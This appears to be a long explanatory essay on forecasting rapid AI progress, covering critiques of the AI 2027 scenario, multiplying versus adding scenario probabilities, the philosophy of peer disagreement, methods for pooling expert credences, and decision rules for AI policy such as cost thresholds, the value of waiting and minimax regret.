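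The writing method also tended to make the story too fast. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step would leave it out every time and produce an unusually calm story, even though the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would be 63%.

Surprises can speed AI up or slow it down, but MIRI's essay argued that the delays are likely to be larger. A breakthrough in chip design might speed AI up by some months, whereas a war over Taiwan or a strict new law could delay it by years. People overlook such delays when they plan building work by adding up how long each stage should take if nothing goes wrong. Lifland said the team had tried not to make the story too normal, but had probably not gone far enough. But any particular surprise would have been unlikely,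 and adding it would have given critics something else to attack.

Several newspapers later compared the team's old mode with its new medians, which made its forecasts seem to have changed more than they had. AI Futures Project complained about this but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. A comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the original scenario's first footnote, which described the story as "something like our mode". Most readers probably remembered the title and the words "best guess" at the top of the page better than the footnote.

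### The critics and the replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, applied the conjunction rule in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, where he called the story "a house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it depended on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying these chances gives about one in 26 billion. He considered 5% generous and concluded that the chance of the story's darker ending was indistinguishable from zero.

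The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which Marcus made for simplicity. If the first condition has a 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all eight is about one in 2,600, ten million times higher. If the later conditions each have an 80% chance, it is about 1%. All three results support his claim that the full scenario is very unlikely, but a planner would treat a 1% chance of human extinction very differently from a chance of one in 26 billion.

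Marcus also raised objections that do not depend on this calculation. The scenario describes a series of ever more capable systems but says little about how anyone would build them. Artificial training data has helped AI mainly with work that is easy to check, and nobody knows how to make such data for a question like how a war between India and Pakistan would unfold. The field also has a long history of failed forecasts, including a 2012 prediction that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017.

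These are good reasons to expect delays, but Marcus wrote two different things about their effect, that one late step would delay the whole timeline and that one failed step would make the whole scenario fail. A scenario that comes true in 2035 instead of 2027 has been delayed but has not failed, and he accepted that he could not promise that AGI was more than ten years away.

A computational physicist who writes online as titotal examined the forecasting model published with the scenario. In one version, the team gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, an unlimited number of doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it started at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes. The team did not use the curve all the way to infinity, but titotal argued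 that there was little reason to choose it. Six curves could arguably fit the existing data, and their dates for a superhuman programmer ranged from less than a year away to never.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team accepted that the model had "important limitations and a few outright errors". In one version of the model with Lifland's settings, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date for a superhuman programmer from August 2027 to November 2029. The team still rejected most of the criticisms and argued that combining judgement with a model is better than using judgement alone.

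A change of more than two years is large for a forecast only about two years ahead. It matters less to the story, because the date did not originally come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the team did most of this modelling late in the project, and that it mainly served to explain their reasoning. So titotal's critique shows that the published calculations supported the date less than readers might have assumed, but it does not show that the date was impossible.

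Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* noted that the team's own estimates for some steps were very uncertain, which a story with a single date for each event cannot show. Lifland's 80% confidence interval for how long AI would take to acquire one of the required skills ran from two weeks to 18 months, and his interval for making AI programmers cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. The reviewer thought the story read like a rationalisation that worked backwards from its ending, but the team says it was not aiming for any particular ending.

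Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science, was less critical. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), he called the story a worst case and did not think it likely, but he found its basic elements "all individually plausible". The ten-step example shows why these two judgements are consistent. He also thought other critics made too much of the timing, and asked whether readers would feel much better if the same events happened 20 years later.

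The team replies that a useful scenario has to be specific. *AI 2027* compares the project to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which can reveal problems even though no real war would follow the script. Specific predictions also let others say where they disagree and check later who was right. The team offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Whatever happens will also include many details that would have seemed very unlikely beforehand. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the scenario just because its exact sequence of events is improbable. It does not show that rapid progress is likely, which the team has to argue separately.

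### Other routes to the same outcome

Rejecting one detailed story says little about the wider class of outcomes it belongs to. Suppose there are five routes to AI that can do nearly all AI research by 2032:

- Companies keep improving today's methods until AI can do the whole job.
- Someone finds a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples.
- A much larger supply of chips makes up for slow progress in methods.
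- A Chinese company gets there first with a different approach.
- A government merges several companies' projects and finishes the work.

Suppose also that each of these five routes has a 6% chance of being how the milestone is first reached. Each route is unlikely, and a critic could write a convincing article against any of them. But only one can be first, so their chances add up, and the chance that one of them happens is 5 × 6%, or 30%. If new evidence ruled out one route and left the relative odds of the other outcomes unchanged, the total would fall only to about 26%.

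People can also get this calculation wrong, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it, give each a modest probability and add them up. Adding is only correct if no two routes can happen together. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each would add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 64%. If the routes all depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be much lower. Twenty scenarios for rapid AI progress, for example, might all assume that a shortage of computing power will not hold research back.

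### When multiplying steps gives too low a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligent AI, thinks people should not estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps leading to it. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes how this method can make almost any event look improbable.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance of passing the last two should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

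Arbital gives several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can produce too low an estimate. People avoid very high probabilities, so they may say 80% when they should say 97%, and the error grows with every step. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by dividing the scenario into more steps. Some of the steps may be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage of Nate Silver's forecast to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth.

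Multiplying the initial chances of each step can make a scenario look much less likely than it is, mainly because success at the early steps should raise a forecaster's estimate for the later ones. Suppose a scenario requires ten steps, and there is a 10% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, each step has a 98% chance of succeeding; otherwise, each has a 50% chance. The initial chance of any one step is then about 55%, and raising that to the tenth power gives 0.24%. The correct chance that all ten succeed is about 8%, which is 34 times as high, because in nearly all the futures where they succeed, research was easy to automate. After four successes, the chance that it is easy would have risen from 10% to 62%, and the chance of the fifth step from 55% to 80%.

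The debate over rapid AI progress has a similar structure. Several of the later steps in a fast scenario depend on whether AI's research ability grows faster than research gets harder. If it does, all of those steps become more likely, and treating them as independent gives far too low a probability for the whole scenario.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, because the conjunction rule is a theorem. Silver's forecast is also weak evidence that the method fails in general, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that Yudkowsky had declared the method a fallacy based on two examples. One was Silver's forecast, and the other was the commenter's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death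 in the hope of reviving them, would work, which nobody can check yet.

In the essay this comment appeared under, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a serious attempt to use the method. They argued that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 only if many uncertain events all happened, and they estimated the probability at below 1%. They tried to account for how earlier successes would affect later steps. For example, they assumed that a world on course for such AI would probably have invented very cheap and efficient chips, and would face higher risks of disruption by regulation and war. They also set a much higher standard for transformative AGI than for AGI in general, so their estimate does not directly contradict someone who expects AGI in the 2030s.

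They acknowledged that their result was much lower than their intuition suggested, but trusted the calculation. The gap could mean that their intuition had ignored how many things could go wrong, or that they had given several steps slightly too low a probability. With ten steps, raising the probability of each from 60% to 75% would raise the total from 0.6% to 5.6%. Before trusting either number, a forecaster could look for the steps that affect the total most and check whether AI could reach the same outcome without them.

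## What to believe when informed people disagree

Few people can check every step of an argument about automated AI research. An outsider can instead ask what well-informed people have concluded, but they disagree, so she has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through simpler cases, such as horse races and restaurant bills.

### The case for meeting halfway

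Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends the equal weight view, which holds that people should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as their own. By Elga's definition, Rosa counts Sam as her peer on a question if, before considering it, she thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement about it.

Rosa and Sam watch a close horse race, and Rosa is confident that horse A won, while Sam is just as confident that horse B won. Elga argues that Rosa should now give each of them a 50% chance of being right. If she could reasonably be 70% sure of her own answer, she could do the same after every disagreement. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she was a much better judge than Sam, without ever finding out which horses won. Elga considers this absurd, even if Rosa is the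 better judge, because comparing answers gave her no evidence of it.

David Christensen reached a similar conclusion in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In one of his examples, two friends who have always been equally good at splitting restaurant bills in their heads get $43 and $45 a person. Christensen thinks each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks that if two equally successful meteorologists study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

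Christensen uses the example of two doctors who have examined the same patient to test the idea that both meteorologists could be reasonable, so neither has to change their view. One doctor gives theory A a 65% chance because it is simpler, and the other gives it 35% because the rival theory fits the data slightly better. If theory A is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor could hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supported the other doctor's figure equally well. Christensen's argument assumed that a body of evidence justifies only one fully rational response. He later told the interview site 3:16 that he had changed his mind and now considered that assumption largely a separate issue.

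The main objection to the equal weight view is that it would leave people with almost no firm opinions, since thoughtful people disagree about nearly every important question in politics and philosophy. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she would expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. A critic could ask Ann to set aside her views on all these questions at once, but Elga answers that she would then have no definite opinion about how good Beth is at ethics.

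The dispute over AI is similar. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually also think that sceptics are wrong about computing bottlenecks and about what test scores show, and the sceptics think the same of them. On Elga's equal weight view, neither side has to move halfway toward the other's position. But an outsider with no settled views on the related questions has no such reason to trust one side more than the other, so on this view she should take a position in between.

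Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the equal weight view also has trouble with disagreement about itself. Some good philosophers don't accept it. If someone who is certain the view is true meets a peer who is certain it is false, she would have to lower her credence in it to 50%. It is then unclear how she should handle her next disagreement.

### The case for following the evidence

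Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed their opinions. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives a claim a credence of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But if the evidence supports 0.2, the second person read it correctly and the first badly misread it, so it seems strange that both should move equally far.

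In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They compare estimates and settle on 0.8. Under the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable estimate, even though neither person has a good argument for a figure that high.

On Kelly's total evidence view, a person's credence should depend on both the original evidence and the evidence that other people's opinions provide. A mathematician who has found a correct proof should become less sure of it if one colleague after another independently rejects it, because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes. How much a person should adjust depends on how strong each kind of evidence is. If a friend with an excellent record at arithmetic says each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, but the whole bill is less than that, the bill is better evidence than the friend's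 record.

People who have misread the evidence usually think they have read it correctly, so advice to follow the evidence does not help them find their mistake. Kelly accepts that nobody can judge perfectly how well they have reasoned, but he thinks people can judge this to some extent. He also denies that two beliefs are equally reasonable just because the people who hold them feel equally certain.

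On Kelly's view, an economist who has carefully studied how fast AI research gets harder has some reason to keep her own estimate when others disagree. A reader who has seen only the experts' conclusions is more like a person Kelly discusses, who knows only that one well-informed person puts a claim's probability at 0.2 and another, equally well informed, puts it at 0.8. Kelly agrees that 0.5 is then at least as reasonable as any other answer. So the two views lead to much the same advice for most outsiders.

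### Who counts as a peer

Real disagreements are messier than these examples. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Matheson distinguishes idealised cases, in which two peers have shared all their evidence, from everyday ones. In everyday cases, many people may disagree over a long period, they have shared only some of their evidence, and it is often unclear who is best placed to judge.

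Elga separates an adviser's information from her judgement, which makes it easier to compare experts on AI. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but does not know that her neighbour has been seeding the clouds. The neighbour trusts her judgement but has information that she lacks. He should therefore adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding:

P(rain, given that the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(rain, given the seeding)

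Staff at the leading AI companies have the best information, because they use new models first and see unpublished results. Their judgement is harder to assess, because employees who own shares benefit if investors expect fast progress. Even honest employees may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with colleagues who reinforce that belief.

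Academics usually have less to gain from the companies' success, but they get access to new models later, and some may avoid the subject of self-improving AI for fear of ridicule. Superforecasters have the best-tested judgement, but it has mostly been tested on subjects such as geopolitics, and few of them have inside information. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters are also a self-selected group, since worries about AI may lead people to take up forecasting.

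Ideally, an outsider would know what a superforecaster would believe after seeing everything the companies know. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data came closest to this. Its finding of an acceleration is better evidence than the same claim from Anthropic's own staff, although METR's researchers may also have chosen their work because they take rapid progress seriously.

Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, which is useful because its colour depends on whether a liquid is acid. Similarly, an opinion is useful only if the person would probably have said something else had the facts been different. Suppose Amina thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2030. An executive at an AI company then says that it will. Amina thinks there was a 90% chance he would say this if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false, so she should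 raise her estimate only to about 11%.

Suppose instead that Amina hears that a professor who has long been sceptical has changed her mind. Amina thinks there was a 30% chance of this if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. The news is six times as likely if the claim is true, so Amina's credence should rise from 10% to 40%. The professor may know less than the executive, but her statement is stronger evidence because she was much less likely to make it if the claim were false.

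### Combining 2%, 10% and 60%

Suppose Amina consults three advisers whom she trusts equally, and their credences are 2%, 10% and 60%. The average is 24% and the median is 10%. She could also convert the credences to odds (about 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5) and take their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. This gives odds of 0.15, or a probability of 13%.

The table shows how the results change if one adviser becomes more extreme.

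| Method | 2%, 10%, 60% | 0.02%, 10%, 60% | 2%, 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 24% | 23% | 34% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 3% | 21% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average makes most sense if the advisers rely on three different models of AI progress and Amina thinks each model is equally likely to be right. One high estimate can raise the average a lot, but changing the lowest estimate from one in 50 to one in 5,000 hardly affects it.

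The geometric mean of the odds treats that hundredfold difference as important. It makes most sense if the advisers are all trying to weigh the same considerations and are about as likely to err upwards as downwards on the scale of odds. Conveniently, it also gives the same result whether the advisers combine their odds before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all three see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The geometric mean gives 31% in either order, while the average gives 49% if they combine first and 38% if they update first. However, a single adviser who says 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others say.

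Taking the median gives extreme estimates no extra weight. This protects Amina from an adviser who exaggerates, but it also makes her ignore one who has good reason to be alarmed.

Forecasters disagree about which method suits AI. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs to a risk estimate are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. One participant in the forum discussion thought there were fairly sound reasons to use the geometric mean of the odds by default, but also a reasonable argument for the ordinary average. Amina's choice depends mostly on how likely she thinks it is that only the 60% adviser has the right model. If she gives that a one-in-three chance, it alone adds 20 percentage points to her estimate, so a combined figure of 13% is too low.

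All three methods give a result within the range of the original estimates, which is sometimes a mistake. Suppose Amina and Jonas both start at 10%. Each hears about a different sceptic who changed their mind for independent reasons, and each moves to 40%. When they compare notes, they have two pieces of evidence, each six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Both should therefore move to 80%, but all three methods would leave them at 40%. If they had heard about the same sceptic, 40% would be correct.

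### Opinions with a common source

Kelly gives an example of how people in the same place can come to share an opinion. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation thought there was an important difference between analytic truths, which are true by definition, and synthetic ones. Most of those trained at Harvard disagreed. Cohen did not believe this was an accident, and thought the students had been especially impressed by the arguments they heard from their own teachers. Kelly concludes that if a student holds a view because her teacher does, her opinion adds no evidence beyond what the teacher's opinion provides.

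Surveys about AI can overcount a view that respondents got from one another. Suppose 20 researchers who work closely together give a 60% chance of an intelligence explosion, and five people who have never met them or each other give 10%. The average is 50%. If the 20 researchers all got their view from one persuasive colleague, they should count as one person, and the average falls to about 18%. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, because colleagues usually do some thinking of their own.

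People can also arrive at duplicate opinions without any contact. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are known to respond to evidence in the same way, their shared opinion counts only once. Superforecasters who learned the same techniques could share a blind spot, for example if they all start by asking how often something similar has happened before.

Surveys rarely show how independent the answers are, so a panel of several hundred experts may contain far fewer separate opinions. It would help to ask respondents which arguments and sources influenced them most.

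### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Amina could also give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. Experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

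This looks like five years of progress almost at once, but a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved at most one, and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Even so, the error fits a pattern. A study the institute published in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and experts in the field had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

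In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest task AI would complete with an 80% success rate on METR's tests by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

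Forecasts of rapid progress have also failed, as Good's did. More recently, the *AI 2027* team estimated that events had moved about three-quarters as fast as in its scenario. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take 16 months.

An error of four months in a year is fairly small, and this record should increase trust in the team's short-term forecasts. But the team graded its own work, and the boldest predictions in *AI 2027* are about 2027 and later. Nobody can yet check whether automated research will produce superhuman AI, or whether superhuman AI will quickly remake the economy.

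Success on benchmarks is weak evidence about such claims. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the median expert or member of the public, but many superforecasters added that an AI win might mean little. Many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data can matter more than judgement. AI companies also get repeated attempts to beat a fixed human score from 2024, so one system might eventually succeed by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the criticisms are reasonable.

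Someone who has predicted programming scores well deserves more trust about next year's programming scores, and perhaps some more about automated AI research, which involves a lot of programming. Their record is much weaker evidence that they can predict whether hospitals, courts or building firms will reorganise their work. No benchmark result would settle the disagreement that Karger and colleagues found over what rapid AI progress would do to economic growth.

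LEAP has started to collect forecasts closer to AI's social effects. One is about the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have up to a year's experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023, but about 7% when the panel answered in late 2025. The median expert expects it to stay near 7% through 2040. Panelists also forecast the share for 2026, so the institute should soon be able to compare their answers with the first results. But hiring depends on the wider economy as well as AI, so a forecast could turn out correct even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

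### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The government must be able to explain its reasons, and a probability alone is not a reason. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

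Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by using past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases, since they have records of accidents involving similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, for example, do not show whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

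Theory can help estimate the probability of events that nobody has observed. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate the chance of a catastrophic one. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technology and government, not physics alone.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, participants' explanations were mostly speculation and made little use of quantitative models.

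They argue that a good track record cannot solve this problem. Someone who predicts elections well may have no special skill at predicting extinction, and ordinary scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and only slightly on those. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

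Combining many estimates does not help if the forecasters share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the bias is upwards, because of who joins forecasting communities and because one scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a figure near the top of her range.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom is open to dispute, because a government that allows companies to impose a risk on the public also owes people an explanation. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody knows the risk, they cannot confidently say that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, which is also why they discuss only reasons for overestimating the risk. But that is a political judgement,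 and someone could reject it and still agree that the forecasts are unreliable.

The argument about scoring applies only to very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of ten unrelated events whose true chance is 10%. Probably no more than one of them will happen. If 60% were correct, the chance of two or fewer happening would be about 1%, so ten events would be enough to cast serious doubt on her forecasts. The harder problem is finding ten events that are similar enough to the automation of AI research.

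Another reader raised a problem that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of normal development. A 1% risk estimate could mean that AI is fairly safe by nature, or that it is very dangerous but people will work hard to control it. The two cases call for different policies, and the number alone does not show which one the forecaster had in mind.

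Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not use the numbers. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, a figure they consider extremely high. But disagreement can be even harder to see when people use words instead, as Kent discovered at the CIA. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known she thought the risk was that high.

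The argument is strongest against treating an estimate of extinction risk as a measurement. It is much weaker against forecasts of AI progress, because researchers have years of data on computing power, software efficiency and test scores, and can check many forecasts within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, provided that the questions are clear and measure something important. A forecast that AI will automate its own development falls in between, because researchers have relevant data on the early stages but no past case of the whole process.

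### A range in place of one number

Someone who thinks any single figure would be arbitrary can give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Amina could say that her credence in AI doing nearly all AI research by the end of 2030 is between 2% and 60%, instead of choosing 24%, 13% or 10%. Formally, a set of probability functions represents her beliefs, and the probabilities they assign to the claim cover the range. Christensen says in a note that when there is little evidence, it seems implausible that one exact number is the only rational credence, but one particular range might be.

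Amina gives a range of 2% to 60% because her evidence does not justify anything more exact. The range is not a confidence interval, since she is not claiming that there is a true probability with a 95% chance of falling within it. A single number cannot show how well the evidence supports it. A person might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim about AI that she knows almost nothing about, although the first figure has a much better basis.

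The limits of the range can be as arbitrary as a single number would have been, since it is hard to explain why the lower one should be 2% rather than 1%. The range is also hard to grade, because Amina can point to the 2% if AI has not taken over AI research by the end of 2030 and to the 60% if it has.

Using a range also makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose Amina sees strong evidence for the claim, five times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule moves the bottom of her range from 2% to 9% and the top from 60% to 88%, so the range widens from 58 to 79 percentage points. If she had tried to be completely open-minded by including every probability between 0% and 100%, no evidence short of proof would have narrowed the range.

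A wide range can also leave her unable to decide what to do. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of automated AI research is above 20%, and her credence ranges from 2% to 60%, she can't tell whether to take it.

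## Which decisions depend on the probability

Amina does not need to narrow her range of 2% to 60% if she would make the same decision at every probability in it. Homeowners insure against fire although few of them expect one, and a government can prepare for rapid AI progress while thinking it unlikely. The probability needed to justify a precaution depends on its burdens and how much good it would do.

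### A threshold for acting

Suppose rapid AI progress would cause $100 billion of damage on average, perhaps $300 billion in one case out of three and none in the other two. A government is considering two measures, each of which would prevent a fifth of the damage. A team that tests new models before release would cost $1 billion. A licensing system would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and would cost the economy $10 billion.

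The government pays for a measure whether or not rapid progress happens, but the measure prevents damage only if it does. On average, a measure is worth its cost when:

p > C / (e × L)

A measure is worth its cost when the probability of rapid progress is higher than the cost divided by the loss the measure would prevent. Suppose rapid progress would cause a loss of 100 units, and a testing team or a licensing system would each prevent 20% of it. The testing team costs 1 unit, so its threshold is 5%. The licensing system costs 10 units, so its threshold is 50%.

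Amina's three advisers put the probability at 2%, 10% and 60%. The adviser at 2% would reject both measures, the adviser at 10% would pay only for the testing team, and the adviser at 60% would adopt both. All three would accept an equally effective measure that cost $300 million, which has a threshold of 1.5%, and reject one that cost $15 billion, which has a threshold of 75%. Amina's choice of how to combine their estimates doesn't affect her decision on these two measures, because every method in the previous section gave between 10% and 24%. She should support the testing team and oppose licences.

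A forecast supplies only p, and e can be harder to estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's April 2026 review of forecasting methods, suggests this is one reason governments make little use of forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance does not learn from that whether a particular policy would change the chance. If the testing team prevented 1% of the damage instead of 20%, rapid progress would have to be certain for the team to break even.

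Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt the probabilities, and they also argue that nobody knows how large a policy's effects would be, or even whether it would help. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely. In that case e would be negative, and no value of p could justify the policy. People also disagree about L, because some count every future life that extinction would prevent and others do not.

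These are good reasons not to trust a single answer from the formula. But a government that refuses to calculate still has to decide whether to pay for the testing team, and the formula at least shows which estimate that decision depends on.

### Waiting for better evidence

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait. Suppose it will learn within a year whether rapid progress is coming, and could still introduce licences in time. The adviser who puts the probability at 60% expects licences introduced now to save an average of 0.6 × $20 billion, or $12 billion, and cost $10 billion, for an average gain of $2 billion. If the government waits, there is a 60% chance that it will need the licences and gain $10 billion, and a 40% chance that it will pay nothing. Waiting therefore gains $6 billion on average, so even this adviser should prefer to wait.

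The extra $4 billion is the value of the information. It is worth $1 billion to the adviser at 10%, who would otherwise do nothing, and $200 million to the adviser at 2%. It would be worth the most, $5 billion, to someone at the 50% threshold. People who are confident either way have less to gain from better evidence because it is less likely to change their decision.

Now suppose the licensing system takes three years to set up, so a year's warning is too short. Waiting would gain nothing, and the adviser at 60% should want to start immediately. A late start might instead only make the system less effective. In that case, waiting would still be better for this adviser if the delayed system could prevent more than about $13 billion of the damage.

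Some real preparations may have a deadline of this kind. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. A company or country about to win the race would have less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the past century happening ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course.

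A government can also pay to prepare for licences without introducing them yet. Suppose that for $1 billion it could draft the law, hire the staff and arrange access to the companies' models, so that licences could start as soon as clear evidence arrived. At a credence of 60%, preparing would gain an average of $5 billion. It would be better than doing nothing at any credence above 10%, and better than introducing licences immediately at any credence below 90%. People who disagree strongly about the probability could therefore agree to prepare.

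*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid burdensome rules for now while they build up expertise, information and legal powers, which takes years. Winter and Bullock expect the cost to fall on taxpayers and hardly affect innovation. They think the stakes are high enough to justify spending an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on this preparation. Even a 5% chance of helping, they argue, would justify the cost many times over.

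The case for preparing is strong, but the argument for almost unlimited spending is weaker. A 5% chance of helping justifies very large spending only if the benefit would also be very large, and some preparations would make little difference even if rapid progress came. Political effort and skilled staff are scarce too. A government with new powers might also use them at the first scare, before it has the evidence it was supposed to wait for.

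### Choosing without agreed probabilities

In all these examples, each adviser has a definite probability. Under deep uncertainty, the people involved cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such situations, and water agencies have used it to plan for a changing climate.

The analysts use computer models to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for what the failures have in common. A licensing plan might do well in most futures but fail whenever foreign companies catch up within six months. The planners could then change the plan, for example by seeking an international agreement, and test it again. They don't need to ask whether a quick catch-up is likely enough to worry about until the end. Leila and Victor could work through most of this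 process without settling their disagreement about an acceleration.

The method needs models that can roughly predict what would happen in each future. Water planners have good models of rivers and reservoirs, but the RAND review notes that nobody has a validated model of how AI capabilities lead to changes in society. A plan could look robust only because the analysts had left out a future in which it would fail.

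Minimax regret is a simpler rule that selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best available choice in the same world. The table applies the rule to the licensing example, with costs in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Total cost in a fast world | Total cost in a slow world | Regret in a fast world | Regret in a slow world |
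|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prepare, then license only if needed | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| License now | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Doing nothing and licensing now could each leave the government with a regret of $10 billion. Preparing limits its regret to $1 billion in either world, provided it can act quickly. If licences that started later prevented only $15 billion of the damage, the largest regret from preparing would rise to $6 billion.

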